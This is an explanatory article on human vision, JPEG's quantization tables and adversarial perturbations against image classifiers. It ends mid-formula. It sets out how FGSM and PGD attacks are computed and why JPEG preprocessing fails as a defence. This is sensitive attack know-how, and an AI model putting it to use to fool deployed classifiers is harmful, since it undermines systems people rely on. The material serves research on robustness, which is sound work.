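# Why image defences designed around human vision can fail to protect classifiers

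## What do people fail to see in an image, and how does JPEG use it?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It can change the classifier's answer from cat to bus and still be too faint for a person comparing the two pictures to notice. JPEG is the usual codec, or method of compressing and reconstructing images, for photographs. It keeps files small largely by discarding detail that people see poorly. Passing a picture through JPEG before classifying it mostly fails to remove the perturbation, at least against an attacker who expects it, although it was reasonable to hope that JPEG would discard such faint changes. The explanation starts with human eyesight, which guided JPEG's designers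 in choosing what to discard.

### The contrast sensitivity function

Any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars whose brightness varies as a sine wave. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of cycles (one light bar plus one dark bar) that fit in a given distance across the image. Broad shapes, such as the shading on a wall, consist of low frequencies, while fine detail such as hair, gravel and small print needs high ones. How well people see a grating depends on the size of its bars on the retina, so vision scientists measure frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. When a viewer steps back from a picture, every frequency in it rises, because the same bars fill a smaller angle.

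A grating also has a contrast, which is how far its bars depart from the average brightness. It is usually calculated as (maximum − minimum) / (maximum + minimum), which gives 0 for a blank field and 1 for bars that go all the way to black. Experimenters lower the contrast until an observer can only just tell the grating from a blank field. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by this faintest detectable contrast, so someone who can just detect a contrast of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 100 at that frequency. Measuring sensitivity at many frequencies gives a curve called the contrast sensitivity function.

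For people, the curve rises gently to a peak and then drops steeply. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...*, put the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on the brightness of the display and other properties of the pattern. *Beauty and the beholder*, an article on visual preference, reports an average peak at or near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks ranging from 2 to 6. By about 60 cycles per degree, even black and white bars blend into grey.

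The two slopes have different causes. On the high side, the eye's optics blur fine bars before they reach the retina. On the low side, neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress one another's responses (lateral inhibition), so a slow gradient produces little signal. Cai and colleagues point out that playing down slow gradients helps a visual system recognise the same object in sun and in shade, because these gradients mostly come from lighting.

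Textbooks often illustrate the contrast sensitivity curve with the Campbell-Robson chart, a single grating whose bars get narrower from left to right while their contrast changes from bottom to top. The edge of the region where bars are visible looks like a hump. This edge differs from the viewer's own sensitivity curve, though readers have long taken the two to be the same. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Tardif, Watson and colleagues, 2021) showed this by having 170 adults and children fit a curve to the edge they saw and then take a standard sensitivity test. Measuring sensitivity therefore still takes many trials per person.

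Sensitivity to colour follows a different curve from sensitivity to brightness. When a pattern varies only in hue, say from red to green at constant brightness, sensitivity peaks at a lower frequency and disappears at a much lower frequency. The density of cones, the colour-sensing cells of the retina, sets this limit. People resolve colour at roughly a third of the resolution at which they resolve brightness, so a photograph can still look sharp when its colour layer is slightly blurred, as long as the black-and-white layer is sharp.

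The sensitivity curve applies to patterns that are barely visible, and its hump flattens out at much higher contrasts. Cai and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which M. A. Georgeson and G. D. Sullivan had observers adjust one grating until it looked as strong as a reference grating of 5 cycles per degree. The matches followed the sensitivity curve when the gratings were faint, but when they were strong, observers matched the physical contrast almost exactly at every frequency. Because of this effect, called contrast constancy, the sensitivity function predicts which errors people will miss but is a poor guide to how bad a plainly visible error will look.

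### Contrast masking

The curve also assumes a blank background, which photographs rarely have. A faint pattern is harder to see when it lies on top of a stronger one, an effect called contrast masking. Noise that would be obvious in a clear sky can be invisible in gravel. The effect is strongest when the two patterns have similar spatial frequency and orientation.

Vision scientists measure masking by laying a small test pattern over a background grating (the mask) and finding the lowest contrast at which observers detect the test. A mask too faint to see has no effect. Once observers can see the mask, the test needs more contrast as the mask gets stronger. But a barely visible mask whose bars line up with those of the test makes the test slightly easier to detect. This effect disappears when the mask is noise.

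How visible a change is depends on the image content underneath it. A change of four grey levels may be obvious in one part of a photograph and undetectable in another.

### JPEG, step by step

JPEG stands for Joint Photographic Experts Group, a committee that two international standards bodies set up in the 1980s. The committee chose its compression method by having people judge picture quality. *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard* (Wallace, 1992) describes a blind comparison in June 1987 that cut twelve proposals to three, and a stricter one in January 1988. The winner was a scheme based on the discrete cosine transform, or DCT. The standard followed in 1992.

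**Colour conversion and subsampling.** A colour image normally stores red, green and blue values for each pixel. A JPEG encoder first recombines them into one brightness channel and two colour channels. The usual brightness formula is

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

and the colour channels, Cb and Cr, are scaled versions of B − Y and R − Y. The standard itself leaves the colour space open, but the widely used library of the Independent JPEG Group makes this conversion by default, as its source code in Debian's *jcparam.c* shows. The same defaults halve the resolution of both colour channels in each direction. A square of four pixels then needs four brightness values and two colour values, where it used to need twelve numbers. Half of the data has gone before any frequency analysis starts, and in an ordinary photograph few viewers would notice.

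**The DCT.** The encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It subtracts 128 from each value, so that they centre on zero, and computes 64 new numbers from the 64 old ones:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the value at column x and row y, both sums run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 when its argument is zero and 1 otherwise. Each DCT coefficient F(u,v) is the amount of one cosine pattern in the block, with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, both from 0 to 7. F(0,0) is proportional to the block's average, and F(7,7) measures a pattern close to a pixel-sized checkerboard. This step loses nothing apart from tiny rounding errors, since adding up the 64 patterns in these amounts gives back the original block.

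The transform separates patterns by how visible they are to people. A pattern with index u goes through u/2 cycles in 8 pixels. Cai and colleagues assume that a typical modern monitor shows 60 pixels per degree of visual angle. At that density, index 1 corresponds to 3.75 cycles per degree, near the peak of human contrast sensitivity, and index 7 to about 26, where sensitivity is far lower.

**Quantization.** The encoder now discards information on purpose. It divides each coefficient by a whole number between 1 and 255, called the quantization step, and rounds the result to the nearest integer. The decoder multiplies that integer by the same step. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 235.6 becomes 15 and is decoded as 240. With a step of 99, any coefficient between −49 and 49 becomes 0 and is decoded as 0.

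The 64 steps form a quantization table. This is the example table for brightness that the standard offers, with horizontal frequency increasing to the right and vertical frequency increasing downwards:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| **1** | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| **2** | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
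| **3** | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| **4** | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| **5** | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| **6** | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| **7** | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The steps are small at the top left of the table, for patterns the eye sees well, and large at the bottom right, for patterns it sees poorly. One step of 16 in F(0,0) shifts the whole block by 2 grey levels, out of the 256 from black to white. One step of 99 in F(7,7) adds the finest checkerboard pattern, which swings by about 24 levels either way. Since rounding is off by at most half a step, it changes the block's average by no more than 1 level and the checkerboard by up to about 12.

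The colour table is coarser. Its first entries are 17, 18, 24 and 47, and 51 of its 64 entries are 99. JPEG applies these steps to colour channels that have already lost three quarters of their samples.

**Lossless packing and reconstruction.** After rounding, most coefficients are zero. The encoder reads them in a zigzag from low to high frequency, so that the zeros fall into long runs, and gives short codes to common combinations of run length and coefficient size. This packing loses no information. The decoder unpacks the integers, multiplies them by their steps, adds up the cosine patterns, adds back the 128, enlarges the colour channels and converts the result to red, green and blue.

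Wallace works through a brightness block from a real photograph. Its values run from 139 in the top left corner to 163, with gentle changes between neighbours. The largest coefficient is F(0,0), at 235.6. The next largest has a size of 22.6, and the one at the highest frequency is −0.4. After quantization with the table above, six coefficients are nonzero (15, one −2 and four −1s) and the other 58 are zero. The packed block takes 31 bits, compared with 512 for the original values. In the reconstruction, the top left pixel is 144 instead of 139, and no pixel is off by more than 5 grey levels.

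### Where the tables come from

To compress as far as possible without visible damage, Wallace writes, each step should equal the "just noticeable difference" for its cosine pattern, the smallest amount of that pattern that a viewer can detect. That amount depends on the image, the display and the viewing distance, so measuring it requires an experiment that fixes all three. The committee's example tables came from one such experiment, for images and displays in a digital television format called CCIR-601. ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), the official text of the standard, describes the tables as "based on psychovisual thresholding" but presents them only as examples and warns that they may not suit a particular application.

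*The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise*, a later study by Peterson, Ahumada and Watson, describes one such experiment. Rounding one coefficient across an image adds a random amount of its cosine pattern to each block, so the researchers showed viewers patches of this noise on a grey screen in a dark room. Each trial had two intervals of about half a second, and the patch appeared in only one of them. The viewer pressed a key to say which, and heard a beep if the answer was wrong. Guessing would give 50% correct, and the researchers set the threshold at the noise amplitude where a curve fitted to the answers reached 82%. They ran 64 trials for each of 30 cosine patterns at each of three patch sizes.

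When the patch grew from 3 by 3 blocks to 6 by 6, the average detection threshold fell by about 16%. A rounding error that nobody would notice in a few blocks is therefore easier to spot across a wide area of sky, so no single rounding step is right for both.

The fixed table also cannot account for differences in masking across an image. JPEG applies one table to all blocks of a channel, so an encoder cannot use large steps in the gravel and small ones in the sky of the same photograph. A table with steps small enough for the sky uses bits on detail in the gravel that nobody can see. JPEG thus relies on a simplified model of human vision, made up of a rough contrast sensitivity function, measured for one kind of display, and poor acuity for colour.

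Most people meet the tables only through a "quality" slider. The Independent JPEG Group's code turns a quality Q into a percentage S and multiplies every entry of both tables by it:

S = 5000 / Q for Q below 50, and S = 200 − 2Q for Q of 50 or more.

The code then rounds each entry to a whole number and keeps it between 1 and 255. For three entries of the brightness table the results are:

| Quality | Scale (S) | Step for F(0,0) | Step for F(1,0) | Step for F(7,7) |
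|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 55 | 255 |
| 25 | 200% | 32 | 22 | 198 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 11 | 99 |
| 75 | 50% | 8 | 6 | 50 |
| 90 | 20% | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The default quality is 75, which halves the values in the tables. ITU notes that with halved values the reconstructed image is "usually nearly indistinguishable" from the source. The JPEG code in Wuffs (2025), an open-source software library, still has the same two tables, formula and default. Apart from rounding and the cap at 255, changing the quality setting scales every step in a table by the same factor. At the lowest settings the cap flattens the tables, and at quality 1 every step is 255. At quality 100 every step is 1. Over the wide range in between, high frequencies get coarser steps than low ones, in proportions that come from the viewing experiment behind the standard's example tables.

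### Adversarial perturbations

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier looks at the same pixels with a different question. Take an image x with the correct category y. While training a classifier, engineers use a loss, L(x, y), a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct category a low probability. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

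find the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The result, δ, is the adversarial perturbation. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most that any pixel value may change. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the full range, so a budget of 4/255 lets each red, green or blue value change by at most four levels. The attacker also has to keep x + δ within the legal range of pixel values. In a common variant, the attacker picks a particular wrong category and lowers the loss for that category instead. The formula doesn't refer to human vision, and whether the budget measures visibility is a separate question.

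Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed the simplest attack in 2014, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It rests on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. Call these rates gᵢ. For small changes the loss grows by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ. To make this sum as large as the budget allows, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

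δ = ε · sign(g)

The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. The change to each value raises the loss very little, but these increases add up.

This also explains why random noise of the same strength is much less harmful. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. When all the gᵢ are about equally large, the random change moves the loss by roughly the square root of 150,528 times a single contribution. The attacker's change moves it by 150,528 times a single contribution, which is nearly 390 times as much. In Wallace's block, JPEG's own errors reached 5 grey levels, more than a budget of 4/255 would permit, yet classifiers cope well with ordinary JPEG files because the rounding isn't designed to mislead them.

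FGSM takes one step, which works best if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way, and in a deep network it often doesn't. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The attacker typically starts from a random point within the budget, moves every value by a small amount such as 1/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Despite its name, the attack is gradient ascent. Ten steps are common, and a hundred is not unusual. PGD needs one gradient computation per step, and it finds perturbations that FGSM misses.

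Both methods need the gradient, so they need access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs. The attacker can still estimate the gradient from many queries, or compute a perturbation on a substitute classifier and try it on the real one. Using a substitute works more often than one might expect, because separately trained classifiers tend to share weaknesses.

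Researchers report the outcome as two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and 35 of them remain correct after PGD at 4/255, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 35%. A better attack at the same budget might reduce the 35 to 10, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on what the classifier would keep against the best possible attacker.

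The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which engineers train the classifier on adversarially perturbed images with their correct labels and compute new perturbations as the weights change. It works, but it usually lowers clean accuracy and takes a lot of computing time.

JPEG needs very little computation by comparison, and its table shows why it looked promising. If an attacker uses a budget of 4/255 on the finest checkerboard-like pattern in Wallace's smooth block, the change can add at most about 26 to F(7,7), however the pixels are arranged. The step there is 99, so the encoder rounds anything below 49.5 to zero and removes the pattern. But if the attacker brightens the whole block by four levels, F(0,0) rises by 32, which is exactly two steps of 16, so the change survives intact. JPEG's effect therefore depends on which spatial frequencies the perturbation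 occupies, and the attacker chooses those by following the classifier's gradient, regardless of what the eye can see.

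## Which image details affect classifiers but not people?

An attacker who follows a classifier's gradient looks for the most harmful change to an image within a size limit. Camera noise, blur and fog also change images, but nobody chooses them to cause errors. A classifier's average-case sensitivity is how much its accuracy falls under random changes from sources like these, and its worst-case sensitivity is how much it falls under the most harmful change of a given size. Nearly all experiments on human vision measure the average case, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. Part of the gap between those results and a classifier's worst case therefore comes from how the changes were chosen, not from differences in vision.

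### Random and tailored changes to a linear score

The two kinds of sensitivity differ widely even in the simplest classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier labels the image "cat" if the score s is positive and "bus" if s is negative. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every weight have the same size w, with either sign, and let each of the n pixel values move up or down by ε.

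The weights are this classifier's gradient, so the earlier comparison between FGSM and random noise holds exactly. A change aligned with the weights moves the score by nεw, while a random one typically moves it by √n · εw. The aligned change therefore typically has √n times the effect, or about 388 times for a common input size of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

Suppose the score for a cat picture is 100w above zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker needs an ε of 100/150,528, about a sixth of a grey level. Image files usually store whole levels, so the attacker can instead change roughly one value in six by one level. Random changes would typically have to move every value by about 66 levels to shift the score by 100w.

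The factor of 388 depends on the weights being equal. If they followed a bell curve around zero, it would be about 310, and if only 100 of the values had any weight, it would be 10. The attacker's advantage comes from the number of values that influence the score.

Adding up weak evidence over many pixels is also what a good detector should do. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, trained a common image network, ResNet-18, to report whether a faint known pattern was present in simulated camera images with photon noise. For gratings its sensitivity was within 3% of the ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the data. For plain disks its sensitivity grew roughly as the square root of the area, because the signal adds up across pixels while the noise partly cancels. On irregular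 textures, though, it reached only about a third of the ideal. People seem to gain less from area. In the experiment by Peterson, Ahumada and Watson, quadrupling the area of a patch lowered the detection threshold by about 16%, whereas perfect summing of a known pattern would have halved it. (Their viewers were looking for random noise, which is harder to sum.)

A deep network's gradient changes with the image, so the linear approximation is good only close to the original image. Random noise can also do more harm than the approximation would suggest. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested people and networks on noisy greyscale photographs from 16 categories. Noise of width 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, cut the accuracy of the classifier VGG-16 from 89.9% to 44.0%, but cut people's accuracy only from 80.5% to 75.1%.

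The arithmetic also does not determine which details matter. The tailored change brightens the whole image evenly if all the weights are positive, and forms a fine checkerboard if their signs alternate from pixel to pixel. A person's visual system also combines signals from many cells, so the number of inputs cannot by itself explain why people are unaffected by changes that defeat a classifier.

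### Faint patterns and masking

Random noise that people notice more easily also tends to change a network's internal activity more. Dekel (2017), in *Human Perception in Computer Vision*, used 1,080 image patches for which earlier researchers had measured how much noise had to be added before a person noticed it. Dekel added the same kind of noise, fed the patches to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, and measured the average change in the network's internal activity. Although VGG-19 had been trained only to recognise the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the changes in its activity explained about 60% of the variation in the human thresholds. A simple measure of contrast explained 27%, and a detailed model of how image content hides noise from people did no better than the network. Another person's thresholds explained 84%.

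Dekel also found a human-like hump in VGG-19's response to faint gratings, and the hump flattened at high contrast. Cai and colleagues got more mixed results when they ran 45 image encoders through nine tests from vision science. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, for other software to use. Six tests measured detection of faint patterns: grey gratings and noise at different frequencies, red-green and yellow-violet gratings, and gratings that varied in brightness or size. Two tested masking, and the last repeated Georgeson and Sullivan's contrast-matching experiment.

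In a detection test, the encoder converts a blank grey field, and then the same field with a faint pattern on it, into lists of features. Cai and colleagues treat the two lists as directions in space and use the angle between them as the encoder's response. If an encoder had human limits, every pattern at the human threshold would produce the same small angle, and the angle would grow with contrast. They therefore varied the contrast from half to twice the human threshold and measured how well the rank order of the angles matched that of the contrasts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They also modified the encoders to accept fractional pixel values, because rounding to whole grey levels often causes a larger change than the faintest one a person can detect.

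None of the encoders plotted in the main comparison followed the human sensitivity curve. As a group, the encoders tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast, and their responses often rose and fell irregularly from one frequency to the next. Human sensitivity shifts towards low frequencies for coloured patterns, but the encoders did not show this shift. The table gives the scores for three families of encoders and two reference points: the raw pixel values with no encoder, and ColorVideoVDP, a program that predicts visible differences from an explicit model of human vision. The contrast-matching score is an error, so lower is better.

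| | Faint grey gratings | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise | Contrast matching (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 (8 versions) | 0.40–0.53 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.26–0.38 |
| OpenCLIP (14 versions) | 0.34–0.59 | 0.35–0.88 | 0.46–0.96 | 0.35–0.72 |
| SAM-2 (4 versions) | 0.37–0.45 | 0.40–0.46 | 0.46–0.74 | 0.45–0.49 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

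DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, comes closest to human vision overall, but it doesn't clearly beat raw pixels on every test. On faint grey gratings, seven of the eight DINOv2 versions score lower than the pixels. On contrast matching, the pixels do about as well as the best encoder, which makes sense because people judge strong contrasts almost at their physical value, and pixel values track physical contrast. DINOv2 does clearly beat the pixels on masking. Cai and colleagues suggest that training teaches a network about masking because natural photographs are full of overlapping patterns, whereas barely visible patterns on a blank field are rare.

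Training data matters a good deal. Two versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, have the same architecture but different training images, and they score 0.40 and 0.88 on masking by a grating.

The human contrast sensitivity curve may be largely due to the eye. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, trained small networks to remove the blur and noise that the eye adds to an image, and the networks developed human-like sensitivity curves for brightness and colour. Training them to compensate for changes in the colour of the lighting did not produce such curves. Deeper networks removed the blur and noise better but had less human-like curves. A classifier trained on sharp photographs doesn't have to correct for the eye's blur and noise, so there is little reason to expect it to share the eye's limits.

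An encoder that responds weakly to faint gratings can still be vulnerable to attack. Vision scientists chose those gratings without looking at the encoder's weights, and the same encoder can respond strongly to an equally faint pattern computed from its own gradient. The grating tests also involve no classification, since they measure only distances between features.

### The recognition channel

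People can detect a wide range of frequencies but use only a narrow part of it to recognise objects. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared this part in 14 people and 76 networks using critical-band masking, a method from hearing research. The experimenter adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time. An observer depends on a band if weak noise there ruins recognition, and can do without it if even strong noise does no harm. The band in which noise does harm is called the recognition channel.

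The test images were 1,100 ImageNet photographs, converted to grey and reduced to 20% of their original contrast. Observers sorted them into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. The noise came in seven bands, each an octave wide (a doubling of frequency), with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band had four noise strengths, and some images had no noise. The people took part online and had unlimited time. For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. The curve's width at half its height is the width of the channel.

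The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image, spanning about 28 to 56. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow channels for letters and gratings, but Subramanian and colleagues had expected a wider one for photographs, which contain objects and features of many sizes. In a 224-pixel image, 28 to 56 cycles correspond to indices 2 to 4 in JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, they are 7.5 to 15 cycles per degree, well above the peak of the contrast sensitivity curve. At least at that viewing distance, people therefore rely most for recognition on frequencies other than the ones they detect most easily.

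The networks' channels were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide. The widest covered a roughly 64-fold range of frequencies, nearly all that a 224-pixel image can contain. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to bother people can therefore stop a network from recognising the object.

The width given for the human channel is approximate, because four noise strengths and bands an octave apart are too coarse to measure so narrow a channel precisely. That width comes from a curve fitted to the average of all 14 people. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves. By that estimate, the narrowest network channel is about 1.6 times as wide as the human one instead of 2.3 times, but every network's channel is still wider than the average person's.

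The 76 networks included a series that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and stronger training widened the channel further. Within this series, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the channel together accounted for 66% of the variation in robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), and networks with wider channels were more robust. At the more usual 4/255, the correlation with width disappeared. Subramanian and colleagues think that even light adversarial training was enough against the weaker attack, so the networks hardly differed in robustness. The correlation at the larger budget runs against their suggestion that narrower channels might make networks more robust.

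Some of the widening may arise because adversarial training reduces accuracy on low-contrast images, and all the images in this experiment had low contrast. A network that starts nearer to 50% accuracy needs less noise in every band to fall to 50%, which could raise the edges of the fitted curve. However, when Subramanian and colleagues measured some of the networks relative to their own noise-free accuracy, the channels were very similar.

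### Mapping sensitivity one grating at a time

A more finely divided version of the test uses a single grating instead of a band of noise. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one grating at a time to a set of test images:

X′ = X + r · v · U

Here X is the image, U is a grating of one frequency and orientation, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They plotted the error rate for each grating on a map with low frequencies in the middle. On ImageNet, a normally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to gratings at all but the lowest frequencies. Some gratings raised the error rate above 90%, although the picture's content remained intact.

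Most people would see these gratings easily. On ImageNet, v was 15.7, an average change of about 18 grey levels per pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, v was 4, or about 32 levels. The maps therefore describe the average-case effect of visible gratings and do not locate adversarial perturbations, which can mix many frequencies.

Training changes which frequencies a classifier is sensitive to. On CIFAR-10, both adversarial training and training on images with random noise made the classifier much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. Low-frequency disturbances such as fog and reduced contrast became more harmful. Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained classifier that scored 55.3% on the most severe contrast reduction, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. The reduced sensitivity to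 high frequencies is hard to reconcile with the wider channels that Subramanian and colleagues measured. The two experiments used images of different sizes and contrasts and different kinds of noise, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences explains the disagreement.

Frequency doesn't explain everything either. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy in fog. Instead, the training lowered its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. The classifier had become more robust to low-frequency gratings, but fog has structure that its average spectrum doesn't capture.

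Unlike people with normal sight, who have roughly the same sensitivity curve, classifiers probably don't share one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) splits the gradient into spatial frequencies, without adding gratings. It finds that each model is consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, but that these depend on the training images, the training method and the architecture.

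### Predictive details that people do not use

Several experiments suggest that the fine detail classifiers are sensitive to is useful for the task. Yin and colleagues removed all but the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving images in which people can see almost nothing unless the images are rescaled. A classifier trained and tested on these images got more than half of them right, with 1,000 categories to choose from. Another classifier, trained on images with only the low frequencies left, which look like blobs of colour, still got over 30% right.

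*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) showed that an ordinary classifier can depend on high-frequency detail even when broad shapes are available. Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original to a person, and a high-frequency part, which looked almost empty. In eight examples they selected, a ResNet-18 classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. Because these examples were selected, they show that the effect exists but not that it is common.

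Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows a limit to this. They trained classifiers on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image, then tested them on complete images. Those trained on low frequencies scored between 62% and 77%, depending on where the split was. Those trained on high frequencies scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' result, because their classifier was also tested on filtered images. High frequencies can carry enough information to tell categories apart, but a classifier trained only on them may fail when low frequencies are present too. Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on ordinary images learns low-frequency patterns first and high-frequency ones later, as its accuracy improves further.

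The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't rely on frequencies at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image is. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

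E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training selects features only for how well they predict labels, so it doesn't favour fur over a faint pattern that correlates with cats.

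To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong. They took an image, say of a dog, and picked a new category, say cat. They then added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary classifier label it "cat", and stored the result with that label, though a person still sees a dog. In one version they picked the new category at random for each image. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, all dogs became cats. They trained new classifiers from scratch on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. The second data set in the table, Restricted ImageNet, has fewer and broader categories than full ImageNet.

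| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong category. A classifier that learned only from visible content would call ordinary dogs "cats" and do worse than guessing, so a score of 43.7% over ten categories must come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in unaltered photographs. The evidence from random labels is slightly weaker, because the perturbation can leave traces of visible features that agree with the new label. Gabriel Goh obtained a small amount of accuracy from these traces alone, in a published response that Ilyas and colleagues cite.

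The result also helps explain why a perturbation computed on one classifier often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled ordinarily trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from these images. If different classifiers learn the same non-robust features from similar photographs, one perturbation can mislead them all.

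Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that fool a classifier without using non-robust features. They don't transfer to other classifiers, and a new classifier cannot learn the categories from them. So the relabelling experiment shows one cause of adversarial vulnerability, but not the only one. It also doesn't show what the non-robust features look like or which frequencies they occupy.

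### Texture

People can see some of the details that sway classifiers but don't rely on them. The standard test uses images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. An observer's shape bias is the share of these images they sort by shape. Subramanian and colleagues use an earlier estimate of 0.99 for people. Most of their 76 networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so they usually sorted by texture. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and some networks trained on very large collections scored higher.

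Texture tends to consist of fine, repeated detail, which suggests that texture bias is linked to the recognition channel. Across all 76 networks, those with narrower channels had more shape bias. Channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. These are correlations between networks that differ in many other ways. Subramanian and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes texture bias mainly to the training images and how developers alter them during training.

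JPEG cannot reduce a classifier's texture bias by discarding details that people don't see. In an image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin is as visible as the cat's outline, and a codec that removed it would damage the picture.

### Ordinary distortions

In the 2017 experiment, noise that lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points halved the accuracy of VGG-16. In a 2021 study, however, the best models matched or beat people on most of 17 sets of altered images, which included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or blur. The study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 90 people and 52 models. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise that cut short any further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories.

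The amount of training data had the largest effect. Standard designs improved greatly when trained on 14 million to 940 million images instead of the usual one million or so. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million, was more accurate on average than people. But people saw each image only briefly, which favours the models, since people might have done better with more time. Geirhos and colleagues limited the viewing time to make the comparison fair to networks that process each image in a single pass.

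Equal accuracy did not mean equal mistakes. To compare errors, they used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

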